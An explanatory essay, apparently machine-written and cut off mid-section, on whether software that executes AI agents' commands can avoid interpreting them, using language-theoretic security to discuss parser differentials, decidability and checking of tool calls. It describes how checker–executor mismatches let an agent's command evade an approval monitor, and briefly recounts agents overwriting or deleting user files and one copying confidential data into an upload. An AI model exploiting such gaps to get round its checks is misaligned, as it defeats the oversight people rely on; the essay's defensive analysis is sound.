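# Can the executor of AI-proposed commands be free of interpretation?

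## What it means for an executor to interpret a command

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as moving files, querying a database or sending a message. The model produces only text. It proposes an action by writing a shell line, a database query, a piece of program code or a structured request, and another component carries it out. If that component does exactly what the text specifies and decides nothing else, checking the text is enough to check the action. But a component that adds its own interpretation can turn harmless-looking text into an action with effects nobody considered.

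Language-theoretic security (LangSec) is the part of computer security that studies such gaps. Its practitioners treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of strings, and the program's input handling as a recognizer, code that decides whether a given string belongs to the set. They focus mostly on network protocols and file formats, but an agent's commands are inputs too. The strings in which a model may propose actions, along with the meaning of each, make up its action language. For any action language, one can ask whether the executor could be a dumb actuator, which maps each accepted command to one fixed operation and decides nothing else.

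### Who does what when an agent tidies a desktop

Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, a page promoting its Cowork agent, includes a sample request that begins "Please help organize my desktop." In the example, the agent sorts more than 180 scattered items into five folders, with nineteen going into a folder for screenshots, and removes three empty junk files and four empty folders.

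The model never touches any of these files. When people speak of a model using a tool, "the model actually only proposes a tool call", as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, explain for OpenAI's systems. The developer documentation in Anthropic's *Bash tool* has the same point in five words: "Claude doesn't run commands itself." What the model sends is a short piece of JSON, a text notation for labelled values. For the screenshots it might be this:

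`{"command": "mv *.png Screenshots"}`

The developer's application extracts the string after the label and sends it to a running copy of bash, a common shell (a program that reads command lines and starts other programs). Bash starts `mv`, the program that moves files. The application returns the command's output to the model as more text, and the model proposes the next line or stops.

The model is the proposer, and bash, together with the operating system under it, is the executor. A developer can put a checker between them that allows or refuses each command. OpenAI's *Local shell* advises developers either to use strict lists of allowed or denied commands or to run everything in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a program can access. Anthropic publishes a small sample checker that splits the line into words, compares the first word with nine permitted program names, and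 refuses the line if certain operators appear as separate words. `mv` is not among the nine, so this checker would have left the desktop unchanged. Anthropic calls the sample "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary".

### From a string to a list of arguments

The proposer provides a string, which is a row of characters with no structure beyond their order. In `mv *.png Screenshots`, nothing marks one part as a program and another as a folder. A parser is code that finds such structure. Its result is often a parse tree, in which larger units branch into smaller ones. For this line, the tree is a single command with three words under it. A longer line might hold several commands, each with its own branch. According to the manual page *sh(1p)*, a shell interprets the string a caller passes to it "as one or more commands", so the parser has to determine even how many commands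 there are.

Under the POSIX standard for shells, which The Open Group publishes, the shell breaks its input into words and operators, parses these into commands, and then performs various expansions on the words. One expansion replaces `*.png` with the names of all matching files.

This process ends with the argument vector, the list of separate strings that the operating system hands to a program it starts. By convention, the first string names the program's own file, according to the Linux manual page that Ubuntu distributes for the system call. If the desktop holds nineteen screenshots, all PNG files, the vector for the sample line has twenty-one strings: `mv`, nineteen file names, and `Screenshots`. The boundaries between strings are now fixed, so a space inside a file name can no longer split it. Some interpretation remains, because `mv` applies its own rule that the last string is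 the destination.

At least three programs have interpreted the text. The application parsed the JSON, bash parsed the line, and `mv` sorted its arguments into sources and a target.

### A question with a trivial answer, and three with better ones

No executor can be completely free of interpretation, because any device that turns symbols into effects interprets them. A relay, for example, is a switch that closes when current flows through its coil. It maps "current" to "motor on" and "no current" to "motor off". The person who wired the relay supplied that meaning, since nothing in the current refers to a motor, and the relay applies it every time.

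The relay does show what people want when they ask for an executor without interpretation. Somebody settled the meaning of its input beforehand, in one place, and execution adds nothing to it. It therefore makes sense to reserve the word "interpretation" for any step in which a component determines something about a command's meaning or effect that the command itself leaves open. Such steps can occur in more than one place, and three testable conditions identify them.

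Single reading is the condition that the checker and the executor derive the same action from every string the checker accepts. In symbols, C(s) = X(s) for every accepted string s, where C(s) is the action the checker derives and X(s) is the action the executor derives. Refused strings do not matter because they never reach the executor.

The condition resembles one in LangSec. LANGSEC's page of slogans says that messages between components must be "interpreted by receivers exactly as they were meant by senders", and concludes that both ends need computationally equivalent parsers. Single reading requires less, because it leaves out the sender. The sender here is a language model, and Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) warns that Claude "might misinterpret your instructions", so checker and executor can agree on a command that the user never wanted. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*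 (2026) describes a similar design, in which every check before execution refers to one canonical manifest of the action, so that two checks cannot approve two different things.

Even when everyone agrees on the action, its effect may depend on the state of the machine. Let m be that state, meaning the machine's files, current folder, settings and running programs, and let E(a, m) be the effect of action a in state m. The action is state-independent if E(a, m) is the same for every m.

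A command is predictable with respect to a given property, such as "deletes no file" or "sends nothing over the network", if a checker can decide before the command runs whether its effect will have that property. For example, a checker may be able to tell where a command will write but not what it will write.

None of the three follows from the others. An action whose effect varies with m can still be predictable in the respect that matters, for instance if it can only write inside one folder. More troublingly, an action with only one possible effect can be unpredictable. A processor is a very simple executor that maps each machine instruction to one fixed operation, but a long enough list of instructions can do anything a computer can do. Even when the list's inputs and starting state are fixed, so that it has only one possible effect, there may be no general way to work out that effect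 without running it. Making the executor simple is therefore not enough, and the command language also has to be simple to some extent.

### A valve and a desktop

Suppose a plant has eight valves and its control unit accepts only commands made up of the word SET, a valve number from 1 to 8, and a three-digit opening percentage from 000 to 100. For example, `SET 3 040` sets valve 3 to 40 percent. Since each value has only one permitted spelling (its canonical form), the language contains 8 × 101 = 808 strings. An engineer can determine whether each command has a single reading by running the checker's parser and the control unit's parser on all 808 strings and comparing the results.

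The command specifies a setpoint, the position to reach, so valve 3 ends at 40 percent whether it started at 10 or 90. A command to open the valve by ten more points would be just as short, but its result would depend on the starting position, and sending it twice would differ from sending it once. The setpoint also makes the result predictable, so checking the command against a rule that valve 3 must stay at or below 60 percent only requires comparing 40 with 60.

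The setpoint command can meet all three conditions when the effect in question is the valve's position and the hardware works. How much water flows also depends on the pressure behind the valve, so a checker cannot keep a tank from overflowing just by reading `SET 3 040`. If the valve is jammed, the command will not move it at all.

`mv *.png Screenshots` is no longer than a valve command to any degree that matters, and it can fail all three.

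The first issue is single reading. A checker that only splits the line into words finds one item to move, with an asterisk in its name, whereas bash expands that name into nineteen items. To derive the same action, the checker would have to match file names by bash's rules, in the same folder and at the same moment. It may not even find the same words as bash. Anthropic acknowledges that the splitting routine in its sample checker misses some operators that bash would recognise.

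The command's effect also depends on the current state. If a folder named Screenshots exists, the pictures go into it. If there is no such folder, `mv` stops with an error when several pictures match, and renames the picture "Screenshots" when exactly one does. The current folder determines which pictures match, and an earlier command may have changed it, because the bash session in Anthropic's design persists between commands.

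People have lost files this way. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move a project's files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. According to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves that followed overwrote all but one file. Because the folder didn't exist, the move commands renamed the files instead, giving each one the same name.

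State can matter even when a command does the same thing to the same file each time. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report's file, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but a monitor has to allow the first and deny the second.

The text of a command also doesn't always show what the command will do. If Screenshots already holds a picture with the same name as one being moved there, the `mv` line will normally replace the existing picture, but nothing in the line indicates this. A checker could inspect the folder first, though another program may change it before the line runs. Prediction is harder when the line starts a script, because a single command that runs a Python program can perform file and network operations that Sistla and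 colleagues call "difficult to predict statically", that is, from the text alone.

A case from Cowork shows a limit of the three conditions. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* reports that the developer Nick Davidov asked the agent to organize his wife's desktop, and the agent's script deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photographs. Davidov recovered them from a backup. By the model's account, the script was meant for a separate, empty folder. The executor deleted the folder that the command named, so the mistake was the proposer's. A checker could have caught it only by looking at the disk to see whether the folder was empty.

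### The reference monitor

The idea of a checker that every action must pass is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. It assumed that one of the users who could write programs might be hostile. Its central proposal was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and permissions such as READ, WRITE or EXECUTE in the cells.

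Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements the monitor: it must be tamperproof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured. The third requirement was the reason to build something new, because GCOS III, an operating system of the day, had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, which Anderson thought far too many to examine.

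The monitor assumes that each action has a single reading and a known effect. This is easy to miss, because in 1972 it was hardly an assumption. In Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, the monitor validates the references that programs make while they are running. Each reference arrives as a subject, an object and a kind of access, with no text left to parse. The hardware then carries out the same reference that the monitor approved, so there is almost no room for a second reading, and the effect of a READ is well understood. Anderson also assumed that the system has identified its users correctly and that the hardware works.

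An agent's command reaches its checker much earlier, while it is still a string. Reference monitors for agents mostly still expect structured calls with known meanings and with targets spelled out in the arguments, as Sistla and colleagues observe, but a shell line is nothing like that. Even with structured calls, someone has to vouch for the meanings. The monitor described in *Agenra* (2026) has a formally verified core, but it requires the application to declare correctly what each tool does and the tools to do only that. If an attacker has corrupted an address directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong person.

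Developers could avoid much of this by offering only commands like the valve's, and many do, but this makes the agent less flexible. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a choice between fixed tools, which are easy to control but hard to combine, and interpreters for Python or the shell, which let an agent write whatever program the job needs but let the developer control only coarse matters such as file and network access.

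The literature offers three broad answers. The first is to restrict the language. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) let the model choose only from a finite set of action types, and a trusted adapter turns each approved choice into a real call. The second is to keep the shell but analyze commands more carefully. *CARE* (2026) rewrites each command into a canonical form and parses it before deciding whether to allow it. The third is to confine the effects. Sistla and colleagues run each command in a disposable layer over the file system, watch what it does, and make the changes permanent only if the policy permits them.

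## What formal language theory says about checking commands

A developer who restricts an agent's action language has to decide how far to go. LangSec offers an answer, which its founders originally worked out for network protocols. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) concluded that some protocols stay insecure, no matter how much effort programmers put into them, because their designers made valid input too hard to recognize.

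### Recognize first, then act

Any program that reads input contains a recognizer, even if its programmer didn't think of it that way. Sassaman and colleagues observed that programmers mostly write this code by hand. As a result, the strings it accepts differ from the ones the programmer intended, and later code processes input it wasn't designed to handle.

Attackers can program with such code. In the LangSec view, an exploit is a program written as input. Its instructions are fragments of the target's code, buggy or not, that run under conditions their programmers did not foresee. LangSec researchers call the set of usable fragments in a target its "weird machine". The more computing power the input-handling code has, the more an attacker can use. In most programs, that code has the full power of a general-purpose computer, whether it needs it or not.

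LangSec practitioners therefore want designers to write down the valid inputs as a grammar, and programs to recognize the whole input before any other code acts on it. Both the language and the recognizer should have the least computing power that will do the job. Sassaman and colleagues write that "computational power is privilege", to be granted as sparingly as permission to read files. Their other principle, which underlies LangSec's slogan about senders and receivers, is that components that exchange messages must perform equivalent computations on them.

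LangSec therefore conflicts with Postel's law, early internet advice that programs should be liberal in what they accept. Programs that follow this advice repair malformed input, each in its own way. When a checker repairs a malformed command, it assumes a meaning, and the executor may assume a different one.

Momot, Bratus and colleagues (2016), in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, turned the advice into seven classes of error that a code reviewer can look for. Here they are as they might occur in the valve controller, whose only valid commands look like `SET 3 040`:

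| Error | In the valve controller | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing (checks scattered through the processing code) | The unit starts moving valve 3 and only then checks the percentage | Validate the whole command before acting |
| Input-handling code with more power than it needs | A general script interpreter reads the commands | Match them against a fixed pattern |
| Input language more complex than deterministic context-free | One field is valid only if it fits text elsewhere in a long message | Put dependent parts inside one another |
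| Differing interpretations | The checker counts valves from 1, the unit from 0 | Work from one clear specification |
| Incomplete specification | No document states whether 040 means 40 percent open or 40 percent closed | Define the meaning, content and length of every field |
| Overloaded field | A percentage of 999 means "switch to automatic" | Add a separate field |
| Permissive processing of invalid input | The unit treats `SET 3 40` as `SET 3 040` | Refuse it |

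To see how much these errors matter, Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that a design free of the seven errors would have averted 35 of them. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input. These are judgments by the inventors of the scheme, but even if the estimate is much too high, many of the flaws were avoidable. They attributed none of the 47 to an overly complex input language. The survey therefore supports the advice to validate strictly and early, but the advice about complexity has to rest on theory and other examples.

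Strict validation has limits too. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) examines ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020. In several of them, the code mishandled valid input. For instance, a correctly formatted picture could make some Android phones reboot endlessly. A recognizer helps in such cases only if its grammar matches what the later code can handle. The paper also reports that developers had not widely adopted LangSec and that nobody had studied how usable its tools are.

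### Four classes of language

LangSec uses the Chomsky hierarchy to judge whether a language is too complex. The hierarchy ranks languages by the weakest kind of machine that can recognize them, and each class contains the ones below it.

Regular languages are at the bottom of the Chomsky hierarchy. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, can recognize them. The valve language is regular, as is every language with finitely many strings. The set of all sequences of valve commands, however long, is also regular, because the automaton only has to track its position within the current command. It cannot track nesting of unlimited depth.

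To check nested structure, a machine needs a stack, a memory where it can reach only the top item. Machines with a stack recognize the context-free languages. The standard example is balanced brackets. The machine adds an item for each opening bracket, removes one for each closing bracket, and accepts if the stack is empty at the end. JSON values nest in the same way, and Sassaman and colleagues recommend something like JSON for passing structured data between programs.

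LangSec sets its limit at the deterministic context-free languages, which are those a stack machine can recognize without guessing. Balanced brackets are one example. Strings of a's and b's that read the same backwards, such as `abba`, form a context-free language that is not deterministic, because a machine reading from left to right has to guess where the middle is.

The context-sensitive languages come next. A batch command might list some files, then the same number of destinations, then the same number of permission codes. A stack is enough to match files with destinations, since the machine can add an item for each file and remove one for each destination. But the stack is then empty when the machine reaches the permission codes, so it can't check their number. A machine that can move back and forth over a memory about as long as the input can check all three lists.

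The recursively enumerable languages are at the top and require a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory. One of them is the set of all programs that eventually stop. A machine can confirm that a program belongs to this set by running it until it stops, but it never gets an answer if the program runs forever. Deciding whether a program will stop is called the halting problem, and no method gives the right answer for every program.

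### What a designer can find out in advance

A question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer. Each time a command arrives, a checker tests whether the string belongs to the language (membership). A designer with two grammars can ask, once and before deployment, whether they generate the same strings (equivalence) or whether one generates every string the other does (inclusion).

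| Class | Membership | Equivalence | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Unambiguous context-free | decidable | open in 2023 | undecidable |
| All context-free | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Context-sensitive | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Recursively enumerable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

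Momot and colleagues tell designers to stay within the deterministic context-free languages mainly because equivalence is decidable there, as the equivalence column shows. They argue that most systems contain several parsers for the same format, so designers should at least be able in principle to check that the parsers agree. In practice, this check is hard even for deterministic context-free languages. Géraud Sénizergues's proof that equivalence is decidable for them is long and difficult, and Momot and colleagues concede that developers could hardly use it to verify software.

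Sassaman and colleagues slightly overstate where equivalence becomes undecidable. They write that it is undecidable for every class beyond the deterministic one, and they treat unambiguous grammars as if they were the deterministic ones. A grammar is unambiguous if each of its strings has only one parse tree. Palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, since each can be built in only one way, from the middle outwards, but the language they form is not deterministic. *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars* (2023) calls equivalence for unambiguous grammars "a recognised open problem". All known proofs of undecidability rely on extremely ambiguous grammars, according to *Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous grammars has not been solved back in 1966?* (2022).

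For agents the inclusion column may matter more. A checker normally accepts only some of the commands that the executor would, so the designer wants to know whether the executor accepts every command that the checker accepts. The wiki page *Context free grammar unambiguous equivalence problem* notes that this is undecidable even for two deterministic languages. It is decidable if the checker's language is regular and the executor's is deterministic, because the designer can then construct a stack machine for the strings that the checker accepts and the executor rejects, and test whether it accepts anything. A short list of valve-like commands meets these conditions on the two languages.

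An undecidable problem can still have many solvable cases. The algorithm in *Automating Grammar Comparison* can prove equivalence for every equivalent pair of LL grammars (a deterministic kind that simple top-down parsers can handle), and users can try it on any other context-free grammar. A companion search for counterexamples found discrepancies between published syntax specifications. The framework in *Detecting and Explaining (In-)equivalence of Context-Free Grammars* (2024) determines equivalence or inequivalence for a large portion of the grammars in real data sets. So a designer comparing two context-free grammars may well get an answer, though one isn't guaranteed.

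### The same strings with different readings

Even a proof of equivalence does not establish single reading. Suppose that commands may contain subtractions, such as 8 - 3 - 2, and that a rule forbids any result above 5. The checker uses this grammar, in which E stands for an expression, N for a number, and the bar for "or":

`E → E - N | N`

The executor uses another:

`E → N - E | N`

Both grammars generate the same strings, which consist of one or more numbers with minus signs between them. But the checker's grammar groups everything to the left of the last minus sign, so the checker parses 8 - 3 - 2 as (8 - 3) - 2 and approves a result of 3. The executor's grammar groups everything to the right of the first minus sign, so the executor computes 8 - (3 - 2) and acts on a result of 7.

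Complexity does not cause the mismatch. The strings form a regular language, so a designer could easily prove the two grammars equivalent and would still have C(s) ≠ X(s).

LangSec's theory is imprecise here. Sassaman and colleagues ask for equivalent computations, which would rule out the mismatch, but they then explain equivalence as generating the same language, which is a weaker property. Momot and colleagues argue from the decidability of that weaker property. Sassaman and colleagues also recommend a practical method that addresses the mismatch more directly. It compares the parse trees that two implementations build from the same input and treats any difference as a potential flaw.

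### Comparing trees instead of strings

One version of the equivalence question compares syntax trees, and it is decidable for all context-free grammars. In *Complexity of E0L structural equivalence*, Salomaa, Wood and Yu (1995) call two grammars structurally equivalent if their sets of syntax trees are the same when the names on the inner nodes are ignored. They credit the decidability result to McNaughton and to Paull and Unger (1968).

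The more demanding comparison is the easier one because the grammars' structure can be written into the strings they generate. Walter's *Structural Equivalence of Context-Free Grammar Forms is Decidable* uses a definition that puts brackets around the result of every grammar step and asks whether the bracketed grammars generate the same strings. The checker's grammar then produces `(((8) - 3) - 2)` and the executor's produces `(8 - (3 - (2)))`. A procedure can read the structure from the text instead of searching through all the ways a string might have arisen, and in this case it would correctly report that the grammars differ. Inclusion is also decidable for bracketed languages, according to *Tree Automata and Tree Grammars* (2015), which is useful when the checker accepts only part of the executor's language.

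This weakens the LangSec argument, because it is possible to check whether two parsers agree on structure even though nobody can decide in general whether two context-free grammars generate the same strings. Salomaa and colleagues proved the structural problem complete for deterministic exponential time, so in the worst case the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the grammars. That might be acceptable for a small action language that a designer checks once.

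Ambiguity is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that checker and executor share one grammar, `E → E - E | N`. The grammar is structurally equivalent to itself, but it gives 8 - 3 - 2 two trees, so one parser may choose the tree worth 3 and the other the tree worth 7. Structural equivalence guarantees matching trees only if both grammars are unambiguous, and Palmkvist, Castegren and colleagues (2019) recall in *Resolvable Ambiguity* that it is undecidable whether a context-free grammar is unambiguous. The usual solution is to use a restricted kind of grammar that is unambiguous by construction, and the deterministic grammars are the best-known kind. The limit that Momot and colleagues recommend is therefore still a good one, but the better argument for it is that each string gets one tree.

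Palmkvist and colleagues prefer to leave some ambiguity in a language and have the parser report it. Their parser lists the possible readings of an ambiguous program and shows where its author could add parentheses. This seems to suit agents well, because a checker could return 8 - 3 - 2 to the model with a request for parentheses, and the model would only have to write one more line.

Comparing parse trees has other limits, even when the grammars are unambiguous. Two trees can differ only because one grammar has a harmless intermediate step that doesn't affect the meaning. The comparison also misses differences in meaning when the trees are the same. If the checker counts valves from 1 and the executor counts from 0, their trees for `SET 3 040` are identical, but the executor moves a different valve from the one the checker approved. Many parsers are also handwritten programs with no grammar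 to compare, and no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing. Designers can avoid most of these problems by having the executor work from the structure the checker has already built, so that only one component parses the text.

### Easy to parse, impossible to predict

Predictability is a separate matter from single reading, and the Chomsky hierarchy is of little help with it.

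In one programming language, programs consist only of whole numbers in groups of three. Each group a, b, c is an instruction to subtract the number in memory cell a from the number in cell b, then continue at instruction c if the result is zero or less and at the next instruction otherwise. If the cells can hold numbers of any size, the language is Turing-complete, meaning that this single instruction is enough to compute anything a Turing machine can. Yet its syntax is regular, because any list of whole numbers whose length is a multiple of three is a valid program, and a finite automaton can check that.

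According to Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program in a Turing-complete language whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

For example, suppose a checker could always decide whether a program deletes a file. Given any program P that leaves files alone, one could write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when P stops, so checking it would reveal whether P stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

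Properties of a program's text, such as whether it parses or contains the word "delete", remain easy to decide because the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem also allows for a checker that rejects every program it cannot decide. Such a checker never approves a bad program, but it rejects some harmless ones. Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is, strictly speaking, decidable for them, but Momot and colleagues consider this of little practical help because the analysis is so hard.

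Some well-known LangSec statements blur the difference between parsing a text and predicting what it does. Sassaman and colleagues write that validating SQL, the main language for database queries, became hopeless once a recursion clause made it Turing-complete, since "recognizing such languages is an undecidable problem". But database software still parses SQL and reports syntax errors. The clause instead ruled out a general method for predicting what a query will do, including whether it will ever finish. Their remark that HTML5 is Turing-complete has the same weakness, because it concerns what a page can make a browser compute, not how hard the page is to parse. They also state without qualification that Turing-recognizable languages are undecidable. Some are, such as the set of programs that stop, but regular languages are also Turing-recognizable, and all of them are decidable.

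Sassaman and colleagues count an input as valid only if it fits the grammar and also triggers a valid step in the protocol's logic. On a more charitable reading, if validity includes what the input makes the program do, a Turing-complete input language can make validity undecidable. LangSec's home page, *Language-theoretic Security*, states more carefully that full recognition of complex inputs "may be" undecidable. Momot and colleagues call excessive power in the meaning of a language "related, yet distinct" from complexity in its syntax.

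This distinction matters for agents because a tool call can be valid JSON and still contain a Python program in one of its fields. Even if every JSON parser builds the same tree from the call, a checker cannot in general predict the call's effect, and writing the same commands in a tidier notation doesn't change that.

### Flaws in processing and flaws in forwarding

A command may also pass through one component on its way to another, as the Python program inside the JSON call does. In *LangSec revisited*, Poll (2018) argues that LangSec researchers have paid too little attention to this. He divides input flaws into processing flaws, which are bugs in the code that parses or handles the input, and forwarding flaws. A forwarding flaw arises when a front-end application passes input to a back-end system and the input makes the back end do something the application's developer did not intend.

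An attacker can exploit a forwarding flaw even when the back end works perfectly, as when a database correctly runs a malicious query. The attacker uses functions that developers built deliberately but exposed by accident. With a processing flaw, the attacker uses functions that developers never meant to create. A bug-free parser therefore doesn't protect against forwarding flaws.

Most people know these flaws as injection. Poll traces injection back to the telephone fraud of the 1950s, though he notes that the attackers had direct access to the interface they abused, so nothing was forwarded. *In the AI Era, Language is Now an Attack Surface* (Kirschenbaum, 2026) retells a later episode from around 1970, in which a hobbyist made free calls by imitating the network's control tone with a toy whistle. The trick worked because the telephone companies sent voices and commands down the same line.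 Kirschenbaum suspects that AI agents are heading for a similar situation, except that any ordinary sentence might act as a command.

Poll puts much of the blame for forwarding flaws on strings. Programmers use the same data type for an email address, a file name, a piece of a web page and a shell command, so the type does not show what a string is for or whether anyone has validated it. A string is also unparsed by definition, so some component will have to parse it later, and the same string may end up in several different parsers. The worst problem for a checker is that an interface that accepts a string often accepts a whole language. A developer who only wanted to let users enter a name may have let them enter arbitrary SQL.

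The traditional defence is escaping, marking special characters so that the back end treats them as ordinary text. Which characters need it depends on where the string ends up, and that is often unknown when the front end receives the input. Until 2012, PHP, a web programming language, had a setting that escaped all incoming data the same way. Poll favours narrower interfaces and structured data. With a parameterised query, for example, the developer fixes the query's structure beforehand and the user's input can only fill the gaps. Types can also separate different languages, or trusted from untrusted text, so that a programmer cannot use one in place of the other by mistake.

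An agent's command mostly resembles forwarded input, because the application receives text from the model and passes it to a shell or a database, which runs it as designed. Processing flaws can also occur, for instance in the checker's own parser. Classic injection differs in that the developer of a web application has a particular query in mind. One defence that Poll describes traces user input through the program and raises an alarm if it changes the shape of the query's parse tree. An agent with a shell tool writes the entire command, and the developer has deliberately exposed the back end's full power, so there is no intended shape to compare the command with.

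Poll treats such exposure as a design choice in the interface, since choosing a very powerful interface makes the front end responsible for preventing its misuse through malicious input. Security specialists have begun to rank the problem higher for language models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* that OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third place in its 2026 list for such models.

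Narrower interfaces reduce the parsing that the back end has to do, but they may not eliminate it. Momot and colleagues class many injection flaws as shotgun parsing, because the back end does validation that belonged in the front end. Poll doubts that designers can avoid this altogether, because the back end exists to process data and may have to do some parsing to process it. If he is right, a dumb actuator will usually have to do some parsing, and the designer can only choose how much. The valve unit has to parse `SET 3 040`, which is one of 808 possible commands, while a shell that accepts any string has to handle any program written in its language.

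## How two parsers come to read one message differently

Even a valve controller has to parse its commands. If the checker has its own parser, the two may build different structures from the same string, a mismatch that LangSec researchers call a parser differential. Testing either parser alone seldom reveals the mismatch, because each may work exactly as documented and the flaw appears only when they are connected.

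### Certificates and network monitors

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. Both the authority that signs the file and every visitor's browser have to work out which name it contains. In *PKI Layer Cake*, Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman (2010) compared the parsers in several programs and found that they could read different names from the same certificate. Sassaman and colleagues recount that some of the resulting flaws would have let an attacker claim a certificate for any site.

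They trace the problem to hand-written code. Compiler writers have generated parsers from grammars since the 1960s, but the specification of the notation behind certificates is poorly suited to that, so programmers wrote certificate parsers by hand and made their own choices in unusual cases, such as a certificate with several names. Ali and colleagues recommend generating all parsers for a format from one shared grammar. Failing that, programmers can build them from small components that make the code look like the grammar, so that a reviewer can compare two implementations by eye. Either method helps only if the grammar gives each string only one parse tree.

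Parsers can also read a message differently when they tolerate malformed input. In 2020, Apple's iOS used at least four parsers for one kind of XML file, including the files that list what an app may do. According to Ali and colleagues, the parsers treated some malformed text differently, and attackers could use this to give an app permissions it should not have had.

Two parsers can also agree on the text but convert it to different values. In C and several other languages, a leading zero can mark a number as base eight. A checker that converts the `040` in `SET 3 040` as a decimal gets 40, but a control unit that follows the C convention gets 32.

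Network monitors had a harder problem, because they had to predict how another machine would interpret the packets it received. An intrusion detection system looks for signs of attack in copies of a network's traffic. Data travels in packets, which the receiving machine puts back together, and the monitor has to put its copies together in the same way. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed how often such predictions could fail, since operating systems differed in which packets they accepted and how they resolved conflicts between them. They tested four of the most popular monitoring systems and found all four vulnerable to every class of attack they tried.

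A stricter monitor would not have solved this, because it would miss data that the receiving machine uses, just as a more lenient one includes data that the machine discards. Some differences have nothing to do with parsing rules. For instance, a machine that runs out of memory drops packets, and the monitor cannot detect this from the traffic. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* calls a problem ambiguous if an important conclusion about a packet requires a second source of information.

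An agent's checker is better placed than the monitors because the command has to pass through it. The monitors only watched, so a packet reached its destination however the monitor parsed it. A checker that refuses a doubtful command keeps it from the executor, so strictness blocks some harmless commands but doesn't cause the checker to miss anything the executor runs.

### The robustness principle

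Much of the tolerance in internet software was deliberate. A 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol advised that programs be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they receive, a rule now known as Postel's law or the robustness principle. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) notes that the sentence before this advice warns of "the possibility of differing interpretations". The principle was thus partly a response to parser differentials. It was meant to keep the network running when programs interpreted messages differently, and many engineers credit it with much of the internet's success.

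LangSec researchers object to the loss of consistent parsing, and Sassaman and colleagues add that errors spread from one program to the next. For example, several web servers implemented an encryption protocol incorrectly so that they would work with Internet Explorer.

Thomson and Schinazi wrote their guidance for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. They reach a similar conclusion, though they worry more about whether programs will still work together in twenty years than about attackers. They think programs must still withstand bugs and hostile input, but they no longer consider it best practice in all cases to tolerate input that the specification doesn't cover, let alone to guess what the sender meant.

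Thomson and Schinazi's main argument is that once enough programs accept an error, every new program has to accept it too, and the error effectively becomes part of the standard. For instance, some widely used servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended in an empty field. The protocol didn't forbid such messages, but client developers had to learn to avoid them. Strictness can sustain itself as tolerance does, because a faulty new program fails at once and its developer fixes it. Thomson and Schinazi therefore recommend "virtuous intolerance", which means stopping with a clear error message that reaches whoever made the mistake.

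The advice allows for exceptions. It depends on people being able to update the software, which is not possible on every device. A format may also be flexible, as long as its specification defines exactly how to handle each deviation. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous" because some engineers doubted that the guidance applies everywhere.

The case for strictness seems stronger for tool calls than it was for the early internet, because the model that sent a faulty call can rewrite it in seconds, and a clear error message helps it do so. Developers will still be tempted to add a missing bracket themselves instead of sending the call back. If they do, they have to add it before the check and pass the repaired call to the executor.

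### The path of a tool call

Suppose the plant's engineers replace the valve language with JSON, and the model writes `{"valve": 3, "percent": 40}`. Several programs will handle this text before the valve moves. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, describe the usual path:

1. The model generates the arguments as text.
2. The provider's API, or a local server that runs the model, turns this text into a tool-call object. Some APIs give the application a parsed object. Others give it the raw text, which is then a JSON document inside a JSON string.
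3. Gateways and routers translate calls between the formats of different providers and write the arguments out again.
4. The application's client library and its agent framework parse the call, look up the tool, and often validate the arguments against a schema, which is a description of the tool's fields and their types.
5. The checker decides whether the call may run and logs its decision.
6. The executor decodes the arguments into its own data structure and runs the tool. It is often a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

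Each of these programs may use a different JSON library, and separate teams often maintain the checker and the executor. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared 17 configurations of parsers and validators, most pairs disagreed on some inputs. A disagreement between the checker and the executor also makes the log inaccurate, because it records the call the checker approved instead of the one that ran.

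### What the JSON standard leaves open

JSON's small context-free grammar settles only which strings are JSON, not what every program will make of them.

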